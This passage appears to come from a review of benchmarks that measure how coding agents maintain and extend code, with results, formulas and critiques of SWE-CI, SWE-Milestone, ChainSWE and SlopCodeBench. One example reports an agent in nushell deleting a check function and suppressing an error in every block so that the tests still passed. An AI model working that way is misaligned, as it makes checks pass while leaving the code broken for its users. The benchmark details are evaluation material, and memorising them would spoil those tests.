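- In poethepoet, a tool for running project tasks, an agent deleted the code that adds line breaks at the end of the help text. Eight tests that had passed began to fail.
- In pydantic-xml, a library for handling XML data, an agent added a call that marks a piece of the input as processed. The call also empties that piece, and the agent had put it before the code that reads the contents.

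Both are local mistakes that running the tests would have exposed at once. SWE-CI's Programmer isn't allowed to run them, although coding agents normally can, so models probably cause more regressions in the benchmark than they would in ordinary use.

However, that rule can't be the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues gave the 453 broken versions to other agents to repair, and these agents could run tests. An attempt succeeded only if it fixed every broken test without breaking another. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 26.9% of attempts and Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, in 30.8%.

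The researchers then split the faulty change into a series of small commits, each with a message explaining its purpose and each leaving the code runnable. They also used an automatic search to point the repair agent to the commit that had probably caused the failure. The success rates rose to 31.3% and 36.0%.

The code to be repaired was the same in both conditions, so the gain came entirely from the extra information about how it had changed. Such information is part of maintainability, but neither EvoScore nor a static measure of the code would capture it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the small commits from that of the pointer to the likely cause.

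Five of the six models that Jiang and colleagues tested caused new regressions more often when they had the history, even though their only task was to repair the code. In tests on a sample of 150 broken versions, GPT-6-Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, fixed all the original failures in 79.3% of attempts with the history, up from 70.7% without it. But it broke something else in 43.3% of attempts, up from 34.0%, and its overall success rate fell slightly, from 50.0% to 48.7%.

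### Shorter patches than the human developers wrote

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the human developers' code. The agents' code often scored better on style, but never on the maintainability index.

The agents' patches were also shorter than the developers'. For the tasks each model solved, the researchers plotted the number of lines it changed against the number the developers changed. For all 20 models, the points cluster on the side where the agent changed fewer lines.

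Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers wrote extra lines to improve the code's structure, such as by splitting it into separate modules, while the agents did the minimum needed to pass. The index scores give this some support. The index normally falls as code gets longer, so the agents' shorter patches should have helped their scores, yet they scored lower than the developers. The developers could have scored higher because they divided their code into smaller units.

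The comparison of lengths is uneven, though. The human changes contain everything that developers did over dozens of commits, including features that no test covers and work unrelated to the failing tests. The agent only had to satisfy the tests, and it had instructions to avoid irrelevant changes. A developer with the same instructions would presumably also have written less.

The pattern is reversed on SWE-bench Verified, where the human patch is usually a narrow fix. Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that agents' patches there are twice as large as the human ones. The two results suggest that agents have no general habit of writing too little or too much, and that the difference in patch size depends heavily on what the developers were doing at the time.

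### Whether a low score means worse code

Using SWE-CI to measure maintainability depends on the inference that an agent falls behind in later rounds because its own code has become hard to change. Chen and colleagues did find that models make their largest gains in the first four rounds and improve much more slowly after that.

The researchers attribute this slowdown to agents handling the easy requirements before the hard ones. The Architect's instructions make this order likely. Creating a missing module may make 40 failing tests pass in a single round, after which only awkward cases remain. Progress would slow in the same way even if the agent's code were perfectly clean.

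A fall in the score is more informative than a slowdown. The set of tests stays the same throughout a task, so the normalised change can go down only if an agent breaks more tests than it fixes. But hard requirements can also cause a fall, since they often involve editing code that much else depends on. The broken code may also have been written by the human developers, as the help text in poethepoet apparently was. Such a regression shows that the agent edited carelessly, but it is little evidence about whether the agent's own earlier work was brittle.

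SWE-CI also gives agents less reason to plan for unknown requirements than real maintenance does. If the calendar library were a SWE-CI task, the tests for the later quarterly view would be in the folder from the first round, and a careful agent could read them before writing the `day == 31` shortcut. The agent still faces the consequences of its earlier changes, but no new requirements are added during the task.

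The rules also leave an agent little room to clean up its earlier code. If the Programmer realises in round 6 that the date handling from round 2 is a mess, it is not allowed to restructure that code unless the Architect has asked for it. The Architect must prioritise changes that help failing tests pass, so an agent that would otherwise tidy its code might get little chance to do so.

Models are also hard to compare because the Architect writes new requirements in each round based on the current state of the code, so two models that start from the same version may be working on different things by round 3. One model usually plays both roles, so a low EvoScore could mean that it plans badly, not that it programs badly. Using the same Architect for every model would help separate these two abilities.

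Even with a fixed Architect, SWE-CI couldn't show whether an agent fails because the task is hard or because the code is bad. Telling these apart would require the agent to attempt the same change both on the developers' code and on code it had already modified. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) makes this comparison.

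## SWE-Milestone: errors that carry over from one change to the next

SWE-Milestone, first released as EvoClaw, makes a comparison that SWE-CI does not. It gives agents a series of tasks in one codebase, where they build on their own earlier changes, and separately gives them the same tasks one at a time on the developers' code. *EvoClaw* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores above 80% for the separate tasks and at most 38% for the series. Agents clearly do worse when they build on their own code, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret because one unrepaired mistake can lower the score of every later task.

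### How DeepCommit builds the milestones

A single commit is often too small to make a sensible task, while a release combines hundreds of interdependent commits into one update and hides how they build on each other. Deng and colleagues chose a unit in between, the milestone, which is a group of commits that together serve one development goal. Their pipeline, DeepCommit, builds milestones from the changes a project merged between two releases. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 do much of the work, with some human guidance:

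1. DeepCommit drops commits that touch only documentation, build settings or other non-source files. It then looks up which earlier commit wrote each line that a later commit changed. If commit B edits a line that commit A added, B depends on A.
2. An agent picks "seed" commits, usually fewer than 20, that introduced something later work relied on. Other agents gather related commits around each seed, and a coordinating agent assigns every commit to exactly one milestone. The agents also look for dependencies that the line records miss, such as a call to a function from another milestone, and they split or merge milestones of unusual size.
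3. DeepCommit rebuilds the project by applying the commits in the new order. A conflict usually means that the graph lacks a dependency, so an agent adds it. Another agent sets up an environment in which the code compiles and the tests load. DeepCommit runs the tests three times and discards any whose results vary.

The output is a graph without loops, with arrows from each milestone to those that depend on it. The benchmark has 98 scored milestones from seven projects in five programming languages, with 109 dependencies between them. The developers changed an average of 570 lines in 27 files per milestone.

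SWE-Milestone includes some maintenance that SWE-CI leaves out. For example, one milestone moves go-zero, a web framework, to a new major version of the library it uses to access the Redis database. But DeepCommit tends to select tightly connected work. When Deng and colleagues compared its graph for scikit-learn with one drawn by a human annotator, DeepCommit had kept 201 of the 373 commits and dropped 39% of the small independent bug fixes. Errors therefore probably spread further in this benchmark than in ordinary maintenance.

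### Following a mistake through a chain

A language model writes a specification for each milestone from the developers' changes, and human annotators correct it. The agent reads the available specifications from a queue and edits the code. Each time the agent marks a milestone as finished, the benchmark tests a copy of the code and releases any milestones whose prerequisites are now finished, even if the agent's code is wrong. The agent continues in the same codebase and session until the queue is empty. It learns about a requirement only when the milestone containing it is released, whereas agents in SWE-CI can read all the target's tests from the first round.

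Each milestone gets three scores:

Recall = fixed / required

Precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

Score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here "required" is the number of fail-to-pass tests, "fixed" is how many of them now pass, and "broken" is the number of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. Because of the added 1, an agent that fixes nothing and breaks nothing gets a precision of 1. Deng and colleagues average the scores within each project and then across the seven projects. They also report the resolve rate.

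In scikit-learn, five milestones form a chain: M1.1 → M1.2 → M2.1 → M2.2 → M2.3. Each link is a strong dependency, which means that later code fails to build or fails its tests without the earlier milestone. Suppose an agent finishes M1.1 but damages a shared function that checks input data, and 30 old tests start to fail. With invented numbers, the next two milestones could go like this:

| Milestone | New tests passed | Old tests failing | Precision | Recall | Score |
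|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1.1 | 20 of 20 | 30 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| M1.2 | 20 of 20 | the same 30 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| M2.1 | 5 of 20 | the same 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The agent makes no mistakes on M1.2, and its work would score 1 if applied to the developers' code. It scores 0.58 because the 30 inherited test failures count again. The lists of tests apparently come from the developers' history, in which those 30 pass. On M2.1 the old mistake causes new failures, since 15 of the new tests use the damaged function. None of the three milestones counts as resolved.

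A falling score can therefore mean that an agent's new work is failing, or only that an old mistake is still there.

### The same milestones, alone and in sequence

The 80% figure comes from running each of the same milestones separately, starting from the developers' code at that point in the history, so task size cannot explain the drop. The drop was largest in scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in sequence.

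High scores on separate milestones were partly a design goal. To check each specification, annotators had a strong agent attempt the milestone in isolation, looked at the tests it failed and added missing information it could not have inferred. After several rounds, the best models typically scored 80% to 90%. These revisions probably don't account for much of the gap, because the first round changed scores by about 5 percentage points and the second by at most 2.

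Deng and colleagues tested 12 models in four harnesses, making 15 combinations. These are some of the results in sequence, in percent:

| Model | Harness | Score | Precision | Recall | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenHands | 38.0 | 37.3 | 55.2 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 36.3 | 37.8 | 56.3 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 29.6 | 29.6 | 47.6 | 5.9 |
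| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex CLI | 28.9 | 27.8 | 49.7 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 24.3 | 25.5 | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Codex CLI | 13.5 | 12.7 | 26.7 | 4.8 |

In their plain-language summary on the *EvoClaw* page of ICML, a machine-learning conference, the researchers write that agents solved over 80% of the isolated tasks and fully completed only 13% of projects. Both descriptions differ from the paper, where 80% is a score that includes partial credit and 13% is a share of milestones rather than projects.

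The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones have replaced them. Claude Opus gained about 10 points between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.2-Codex, so current models would probably score above 38%. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro.

As the runs continued, cumulative recall grew almost linearly, while precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents can still build new features and mainly fail to protect old ones. But the new work seems to suffer too. Under their formula, an average score of 80% requires an average recall of at least 67%, even with perfect precision. Opus 4.6 reached only about 56% in sequence.

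### How errors spread and whether agents repaired them

To trace individual mistakes, Deng and colleagues followed every test that went from passing to failing in the runs of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. In later milestones, a growing share of the problems were failures inherited from earlier milestones or tests that could no longer run.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the agent's code with the developers' and classify the original mistakes. Logic errors, where the agent made a needed change incorrectly, caused about 57% of the recorded events. Omissions and unnecessary edits caused the rest. A model made these judgements, so the exact shares are uncertain.

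Agents repaired some of their earlier mistakes, but Deng and Chen write in *EvoClaw*, a guest post on the OpenHands blog, that regressions piled up faster than agents could fix them. The instructions may have contributed. They tell the agent to check for regressions before it submits a milestone, but they also say it can't edit a milestone after submission, and they never tell it to look for older failures. An agent could reasonably conclude that it should leave finished work alone.

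Deng and Chen also project that Opus 4.6's score would level off at about 45% if the series went on. They fit a curve of the form y = a(1 − e^(−bx)), which always levels off at a, so the projection is weak evidence that more work would never get the agent further.

Some of the damage doesn't show up in tests. In nushell, a command-line shell, one milestone required the compiler to report an error when `break` appears outside a loop. The agent deleted the function that checks whether code is inside a loop and suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests passed because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the misplaced `break`. If a later change needed the deleted function, the agent would have to rebuild it.

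Agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests had the worst scores. Within each harness, models that read and searched more of the codebase tended to do better. This doesn't show that more reading would help a weak model, since stronger models may do more of it.

### SWE-EVO: one large task

Comparing the 38% with a SWE-bench score would mix the effect of accumulated errors with the effect of larger tasks. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the effect of size alone, because every task starts from human-written code and is scored once, at the end. It has 48 tasks built from seven Python projects. The agent receives the code of one release, the notes for the next release and the text of any linked issues and pull requests, and has to produce the next release. The developers changed 611 lines on average, close to the size of a SWE-Milestone task.

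GPT-5.2 resolved 22.9% of these tasks in the SWE-agent harness, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks that no agent solved averaged about 15 linked pull requests each, while the easiest group averaged fewer than two. So agents can do badly on large changes even without inheriting failures from an earlier task.

Agents score 80% on separate milestones of a similar size, and much of the difference from SWE-EVO could come from the scoring. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 80 new tests and breaks one old test. SWE-EVO would count the task as unresolved. Its partial-credit measure, Fix Rate, is the share of fail-to-pass tests fixed, but it drops to zero if any old test breaks. SWE-Milestone's formula would give the same result a score of 0.85. SWE-Milestone's specifications are also more explicit than release notes.

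Le and colleagues report a best result of 25%, by GPT-5.4, with a 95% interval of 15% to 39%. But their results table shows higher scores in SWE-agent, 39.6% for GLM-4.7 and 37.5% for GLM-5. The same models scored only 4.2% and 8.3% in OpenHands, which they take as a sign that the harness matters. In their difficulty analysis, about 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and harness. That leaves about 17 solved tasks, fewer than the 19 that 39.6% implies, so either this analysis omits the GLM runs or one of the figures is wrong.

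*SWE-Chain* (2026) arranges release-sized upgrades in 12 sequences, so agents have to build on their own earlier work. It reports an average resolve rate of 44.8% across nine configurations. That is higher than any result on SWE-EVO, which has no sequences. But SWE-Chain's specifications combine release notes with details from the developers' code, and differences like this make comparisons between benchmarks a poor way to measure accumulated errors.

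### SWE-STEPS: the same pull requests in three arrangements

A better way is to keep the tasks fixed and change only how the agent receives them. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) does this with SWE-STEPS, a collection of 963 pull requests from six Python projects, grouped into 168 chains of 3 to 11. In the isolated setup, the agent starts each pull request from the developers' code. In the sequential setup, it works through the chain in one conversation, building on its own code, and the tests from earlier pull requests still apply. In the third setup, it gets all the requirements at once.

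The researchers ran five models on 15 chains containing 80 pull requests. The share completed was:

| Model | Isolated | In sequence | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.3% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | 43.8% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.3% | 31.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 43.8% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Every model did worse in sequence, by between 7.5 and 22.5 points. Most of the drop came from one project, the SQL translator sqlglot. Across the five models, completion fell from 50% to 16% in sqlglot, compared with 56% to 48% in the other five projects combined. The sqlglot work consists of two chains totaling 20 pull requests, so its larger drop may be due to the length of the chains or to something particular to that project.

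Accumulated errors in the code are only part of the explanation. Shastry and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to classify 45 failures by Sonnet 4.5 in the sequential runs, and it attributed 20 to the agent working on an earlier request instead of the current one. In one chain for the data library pandas, the agent's third task was to fix a crash, but it saw test output from the first pull request and reimplemented that feature. A new session might have avoided the mistake even with the same code.

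The researchers also compared the agents' code with the developers' code in three projects and found that agents tended to add more complexity and technical debt. In haystack, a library for building AI applications, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven pull requests in sequence, but the resulting code had much more estimated technical debt than the developers' version.

### ChainSWE: the conversation or the code

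*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tests separately how a long conversation and the agent's own earlier code affect its later work. It groups 304 bug fixes from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, almost all three bugs long. Agents tried to fix the bugs under three conditions: starting each time from the developers' code, building on their own code in a new conversation for each bug, and building on their own code in a single conversation.

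On average, seven models resolved 58.9% of the bugs from the developers' code, 36.5% from their own code with a new conversation, and 36.9% with a continuing one. So the state of the code explains the drop, and the long conversation adds little to it. GPT-5.5 was the only model that clearly benefited from remembering its earlier work. Its results by position in the chain were:

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
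|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Own code, new conversation | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Own code, same conversation | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |

The later bugs are not harder in themselves, since the model solved more of them when it started from correct code.

Two cases show how an earlier fix can cause a later failure. In amaranth, a tool for designing hardware, the developers fixed a bug by changing four files. The agent also rewrote three unrelated files. The next issue concerned two of those three, and all eight of its tests failed. In MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the developers changed five files for one fix, while the agent changed only the two that the issue named. The agent later made the right change for another bug, but a test failed because it relied on changes missing from the earlier fix. Among the later failures that Jin and colleagues could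 trace to one shared file, missing edits outnumbered excess edits by about nine to one.

The MONAI case also shows a weakness in sequential benchmarks. The later tests were written for the developers' code, and the first issue gave the agent little reason to make the other three changes. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests contain requirements nobody could infer from the earlier issues. Some of the "errors" that carry over are therefore only differences from what the developers happened to do.

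In both Jin and colleagues' benchmark and SWE-STEPS, most of the drop in performance when agents build on their own code seems to come from earlier fixes that were wrong or incomplete. There is little sign that working but untidy code gets in the way. Jin and colleagues found that agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of the chains when they started from the developers' code each time, and in 17.0% when they built on their own. The second figure should be much lower if patches that pass their tests often left code that was hard to change. In SWE-STEPS, the five models together completed 8 of 75 chains in isolation and 9 in sequence. This evidence is limited because the chains an agent can finish are probably the easier ones, and three bugs may be too few for untidy code to become a problem.

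## SlopCodeBench: what happens when agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts agents with an empty folder, whereas the sequential benchmarks described so far start them with code that human developers wrote. The agent writes a program and then extends it up to seven times, while the researchers measure the code's structure and behaviour. In about three-quarters of the runs, complexity became more concentrated and the code more repetitive. But the main measure of structure had almost no correlation with failure at the next step, so it is unclear how much this decay hurts the agents' performance.

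### Specifications without a design

The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. Each checkpoint is a written specification of what a command-line tool or web service must accept and return. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures. The tests run the finished program from outside and compare its output with the expected output, so a correct solution can't fail for using the wrong function name, as it can on some SWE-bench tests. In principle a solution could be in any language, but Orlanski and colleagues evaluated only Python because of the cost.

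At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new specification and the folder as it left it. The conversation starts fresh, so the agent must work out its earlier design by reading the code. It sees a few examples in the specification but never the tests or their results, and it doesn't know what later checkpoints will require.

The researchers wrote the problems by hand and dropped any that a leading agent could solve in a single attempt, which keeps scores low by design. Every checkpoint after the first is a request for new features, never for a bug fix or a clean-up, so the agent decides whether to do any upkeep.

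### Five checkpoints of a code-search tool

The paper's running example, `code_search`, is a tool that finds pieces of code in a folder:

1. Search Python files for exact text or a regular expression (a compact notation for text patterns), and print the file, line and column of each match.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too, with rules that can be limited to certain languages.
3. Match code by its structure. In a pattern such as `$X == $X`, the placeholder `$X` stands for any single piece of code. Both occurrences must match the same text, so this rule would find values compared with themselves.
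4. Add rules that select particular kinds of code element, and fix matches automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

A loop over the files and Python's built-in text search are enough for the first two checkpoints. They fail at the third because text search can't reliably find where an expression begins and ends. The tool now needs a parser for each language. An agent that scattered language-specific checks through its code at the start has to find and extend them at checkpoints 2 and 5, while one that kept everything about a language in one place only has to add entries there.

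In one solution, the function `find_matches_in_file()` had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint. A single loop contained branches for every kind of rule and every source of matches.

### Structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues designed their first measure to detect functions like that one. They give each function a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity (CC) and its number of source lines (SLOC):

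mass = CC × √SLOC

Erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

The square root reduces the effect of length, so that complexity counts for more. Erosion is 0 when no function has a complexity above 10, and 1 when every function does. For an invented program with three functions, the masses are:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
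| B | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| C | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

Only C is above the threshold, so erosion is 120 / 161 = 0.75.

Now suppose a programmer splits C into two functions of 50 lines, each with a complexity of 6. Each has a mass of about 42, neither is above the threshold, and erosion drops to zero. (A plain split would usually give complexities of 6 and 7, since each function's count starts at one, but the result is the same.)

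The split doesn't change what the program does, and the number of branches stays about the same. Erosion is zero whether or not the split made the code easier to understand. A good reviewer would have asked for it if C was doing two separate jobs. But if the programmer cut C in the middle and now passes a dozen variables from the first half to the second, readers have to follow two functions to understand one job.

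The threshold also makes the measure change abruptly. A function with a complexity of 10 adds nothing to the numerator, but with one more `if`, the function's whole mass counts. Because erosion is a share, an agent could also lower it without changing C. Adding twenty two-line functions that only call another function would lower the example's erosion from 0.75 to about 0.63.

Something like this may have happened with GPT-5.4. Orlanski, who leads the project, compared it with GPT-5.3 Codex on an earlier version of the benchmark with 20 problems. GPT-5.4 wrote shorter functions and less repetitive code. In `code_search`, GPT-5.3 Codex had put the loading and checking of rules into one 108-line function, while GPT-5.4 split the job sensibly and added a useful check that the older model had left out. But the average number of trivial wrappers, functions that only call another function, rose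 from 3 to 7, and the number of classes rose by 53%. The share of tests passed fell from 66% to 63%. Orlanski believes that OpenAI trained the model in response to complaints about sloppy code, and that it learned to favour small functions too strongly. His explanation is a guess, but the wrappers show that code can score better on erosion while gaining other clutter.

### Verbosity

The second measure is simpler:

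Verbosity = lines that are flagged or duplicated / all lines

A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once. The researchers flag lines using 137 rules for wasteful code, which they run with ast-grep, the structural search tool that inspired `code_search`. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the project, gives examples of the rules on its public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*. One rule flags code that converts data to text and back just to copy it, which is real waste. Another flags `a < b and b < c` because Python allows the shorter `a < b < c`, though choosing between them is mostly a matter of taste.

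Verbosity scores depend heavily on the version of the measure. Snorkel AI listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.30 in an earlier copy of the leaderboard and 0.43 in the November 2026 copy, although its solve rate had not changed. Its erosion score barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.70. The newer copy also has a column for the share of lines that the rules flag. It lists GPT-5.5 at 89% in that column and 32% for verbosity. This combination is impossible under the leaderboard's own definitions, so at least one of the two columns must measure something else.

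### How many checkpoints agents pass

Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates. The strict rate requires a program to pass every test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier checkpoints' tests. The core rate covers only behaviour that the specification mentions or shows, and leaves out the hidden tests of error handling and less obvious cases.

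The paper covers 15 models from late 2025 to spring 2026. GPT-5.5 had the best strict rate, 14.8%, or 29 of the 196 checkpoints. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. The November leaderboard includes newer models:

| Model (reasoning effort) | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Sol (medium) | 15.3% | 25.5% | 67.9% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
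| GPT-5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (extra high) | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |

GPT-6 Astra passed only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5, a surprisingly small gain given how quickly scores have risen on other coding benchmarks. Agents may be bad at anticipating edge cases, but some hidden tests may also require behaviour that the specifications leave unclear. OpenAI found this problem in many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited. Orlanski and colleagues checked that every problem was solvable in principle, but they don't report scores for human programmers, which would help distinguish these explanations.

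Agents score lower at later checkpoints of a problem. The core rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. It was 2.5 times the isolated rate at the first checkpoint and 5.4 times at the last, which implies that the isolated rate fell from about 26% to 7%. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled.

Scores may be lower at later checkpoints because of the agents' own earlier code or because those checkpoints are harder, and SlopCodeBench can't separate the two. ChainSWE could, because its agents also attempted each bug on the developers' code. Even SlopCodeBench's isolated rate comes from programs built on the agent's earlier work, and it leaves out only the old tests. A crash also counts as a failure at every remaining checkpoint, which lowers the later scores further.

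### How the code changed

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, partly because the programs got bigger. The average complexity of the most complex function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0, which is harder to explain by program size because a larger program doesn't need larger functions.

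The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.7's solution to `forge`, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. At the first checkpoint, its `main()` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library to read the command-line options. By the eighth, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, and `main()` had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The loop has two almost identical branches for each of seven options, such as one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`, although a short helper function could have handled all seven options.

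Copying accounts for most of the growth in verbosity. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of lines flagged by the rules grew by only 0.3%. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski describes agents copying and pasting code where they needed to refactor it. In another post, Orlanski reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tended to copy code and let it sprawl, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Both models wrote oversized functions.

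Agents also don't update old code when their own style changes. Python has an older and a newer notation for declaring the types of values. Orlanski found that when GPT-5.4 used the older notation at the first checkpoint, it left those declarations in place through all later checkpoints, even as it wrote new code in the newer notation. Seven of its 20 final programs mixed the two. This is harmless to users, but perfective maintenance normally removes such inconsistencies.

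### The comparison with 473 human repositories

To see whether human code decays in the same way, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories on GitHub. They sampled up to 30 commits at random from each project's history, 13,667 in total. The levels at each repository's latest commit, grouped by the number of GitHub stars, were:

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 stars | 0.21 | 0.33 |
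| 100 to 1,000 stars | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 stars | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 stars or more | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| All human repositories | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents, all checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the code in the human repositories. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human repositories, which is close to what chance would produce. The difference was much smaller for verbosity, which rose in 75.5% of the agents' runs and 68% of the human repositories.

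The difference in levels is probably real, at least for agents with no instructions about quality. Hobby projects scored about the same as famous ones, so popularity and the extra scrutiny it brings don't seem to explain it. Sebastian (2026), who works on measuring sloppy code at the software company Earendil, gives some outside support in *If coding is solved, what now?*. He found erosion as high as 0.75 in agent-written projects of his own.

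The verbosity comparison is less fair than the erosion one. The researchers based their rules partly on wasteful patterns they had seen agents produce, so the rules are likely to miss waste more typical of people. Duplication can also be deliberate. The machine-learning library transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, higher than the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each model family.

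The type of program may matter too. Agents in SlopCodeBench write command-line tools and servers, and programmers often use long chains of branches in such programs to read options and direct each request to the right code. The human sample includes many libraries, which need less of this branching. Even so, scikit-learn and SciPy, two respected scientific libraries, have erosion scores of 0.41 and 0.44, so software can score well above the human average and still be useful for many years.

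The comparison of erosion rates is the weakest part. Erosion grew by 0.026 per checkpoint for agents and by a median of 0.005 for humans, and Orlanski and colleagues conclude that agents accumulate it five times faster. But each agent checkpoint adds a new set of features, while each human checkpoint is a randomly chosen commit that may come a day or several years after the previous one.

Size also distorts the comparison. The agents' programs start from nothing, and GPT-5.4's averaged about 3,100 lines in the earlier version of the benchmark, while the human repositories run up to two million lines. Because erosion is a proportion, one bad function can change it much more in a small program than in a large one. Most of the sampled human commits also come from projects that already had an established structure. A better comparison would follow human projects through their first few features,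 or have programmers solve the same 36 problems.

AI may have written some of the code counted as human. In the 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, typical erosion was only 0.014 higher in the later period, so AI-written code can't have changed the averages much.

### Asking for cleaner code

The standard prompt told agents to implement the specification fully and added, "That is all you need to do." An agent that took this literally had no reason to tidy its code. Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts on three models. The "anti-slop" prompt forbade giant functions and told the agent to minimize unnecessary checks, deep nesting, long if/else chains and similar habits. The "plan-first" prompt told it to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor, and listed much the same habits to avoid.

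| Model | Prompt | Strict solve rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
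| GPT-5.5 | standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt cut average erosion by a third to more than half. With it, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had lower erosion than the average human repository and only slightly higher verbosity. The statement that agents' code is twice as eroded as human code therefore applies to agents that weren't asked to write clean code.

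The prompts mostly lowered the initial levels of erosion and verbosity, which still grew by an average of about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the only combination whose code improved from start to finish. If decay continues at the same rate, a long project using these prompts would still become as eroded and verbose as one without them, but later.

Correctness also fell with both prompts. GPT-5.5 passed 29 checkpoints with the standard prompt, 18 with the anti-slop prompt and 16 with the plan-first prompt. Its core rate changed much less, so most of the loss came from edge cases, error handling or older features. Both prompts discourage "extra defensive checks", which may have led agents to leave out checks that the hidden tests required. The gains in quality also call for some caution, because the prompts name several of the habits that the two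 measures count, and an agent can avoid those habits without making its code easier to change.

Giving a model more time to reason had a similar effect. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at extra-high effort. The cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17, and the strict solve rate fell from 14.3% to 12.8%.

### Whether erosion predicts failure

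If eroded code is harder to extend, an agent with high erosion at one checkpoint should do worse at the next. Orlanski and colleagues tested this in an appendix. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Measure at one checkpoint | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
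| Complexity of the worst function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next checkpoint will go well. The choice of threshold doesn't explain this, since the researchers tried cutoffs of 8, 10 and 12, each with three ways of weighting length, and the best of the nine versions reached only −0.14. Similarly, on the leaderboard, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion of all 34 runs but the second-highest strict solve rate.

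A plain line count does better on both outcomes, though perhaps partly because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, which may be harder anyway. Sebastian also found the change in line count surprisingly effective as a sign of sloppy code, but expects it to stop working once anyone optimises for it. It can mislead even when nobody does, since agents in SWE-CI wrote shorter patches than the developers and still scored lower on the maintainability index.

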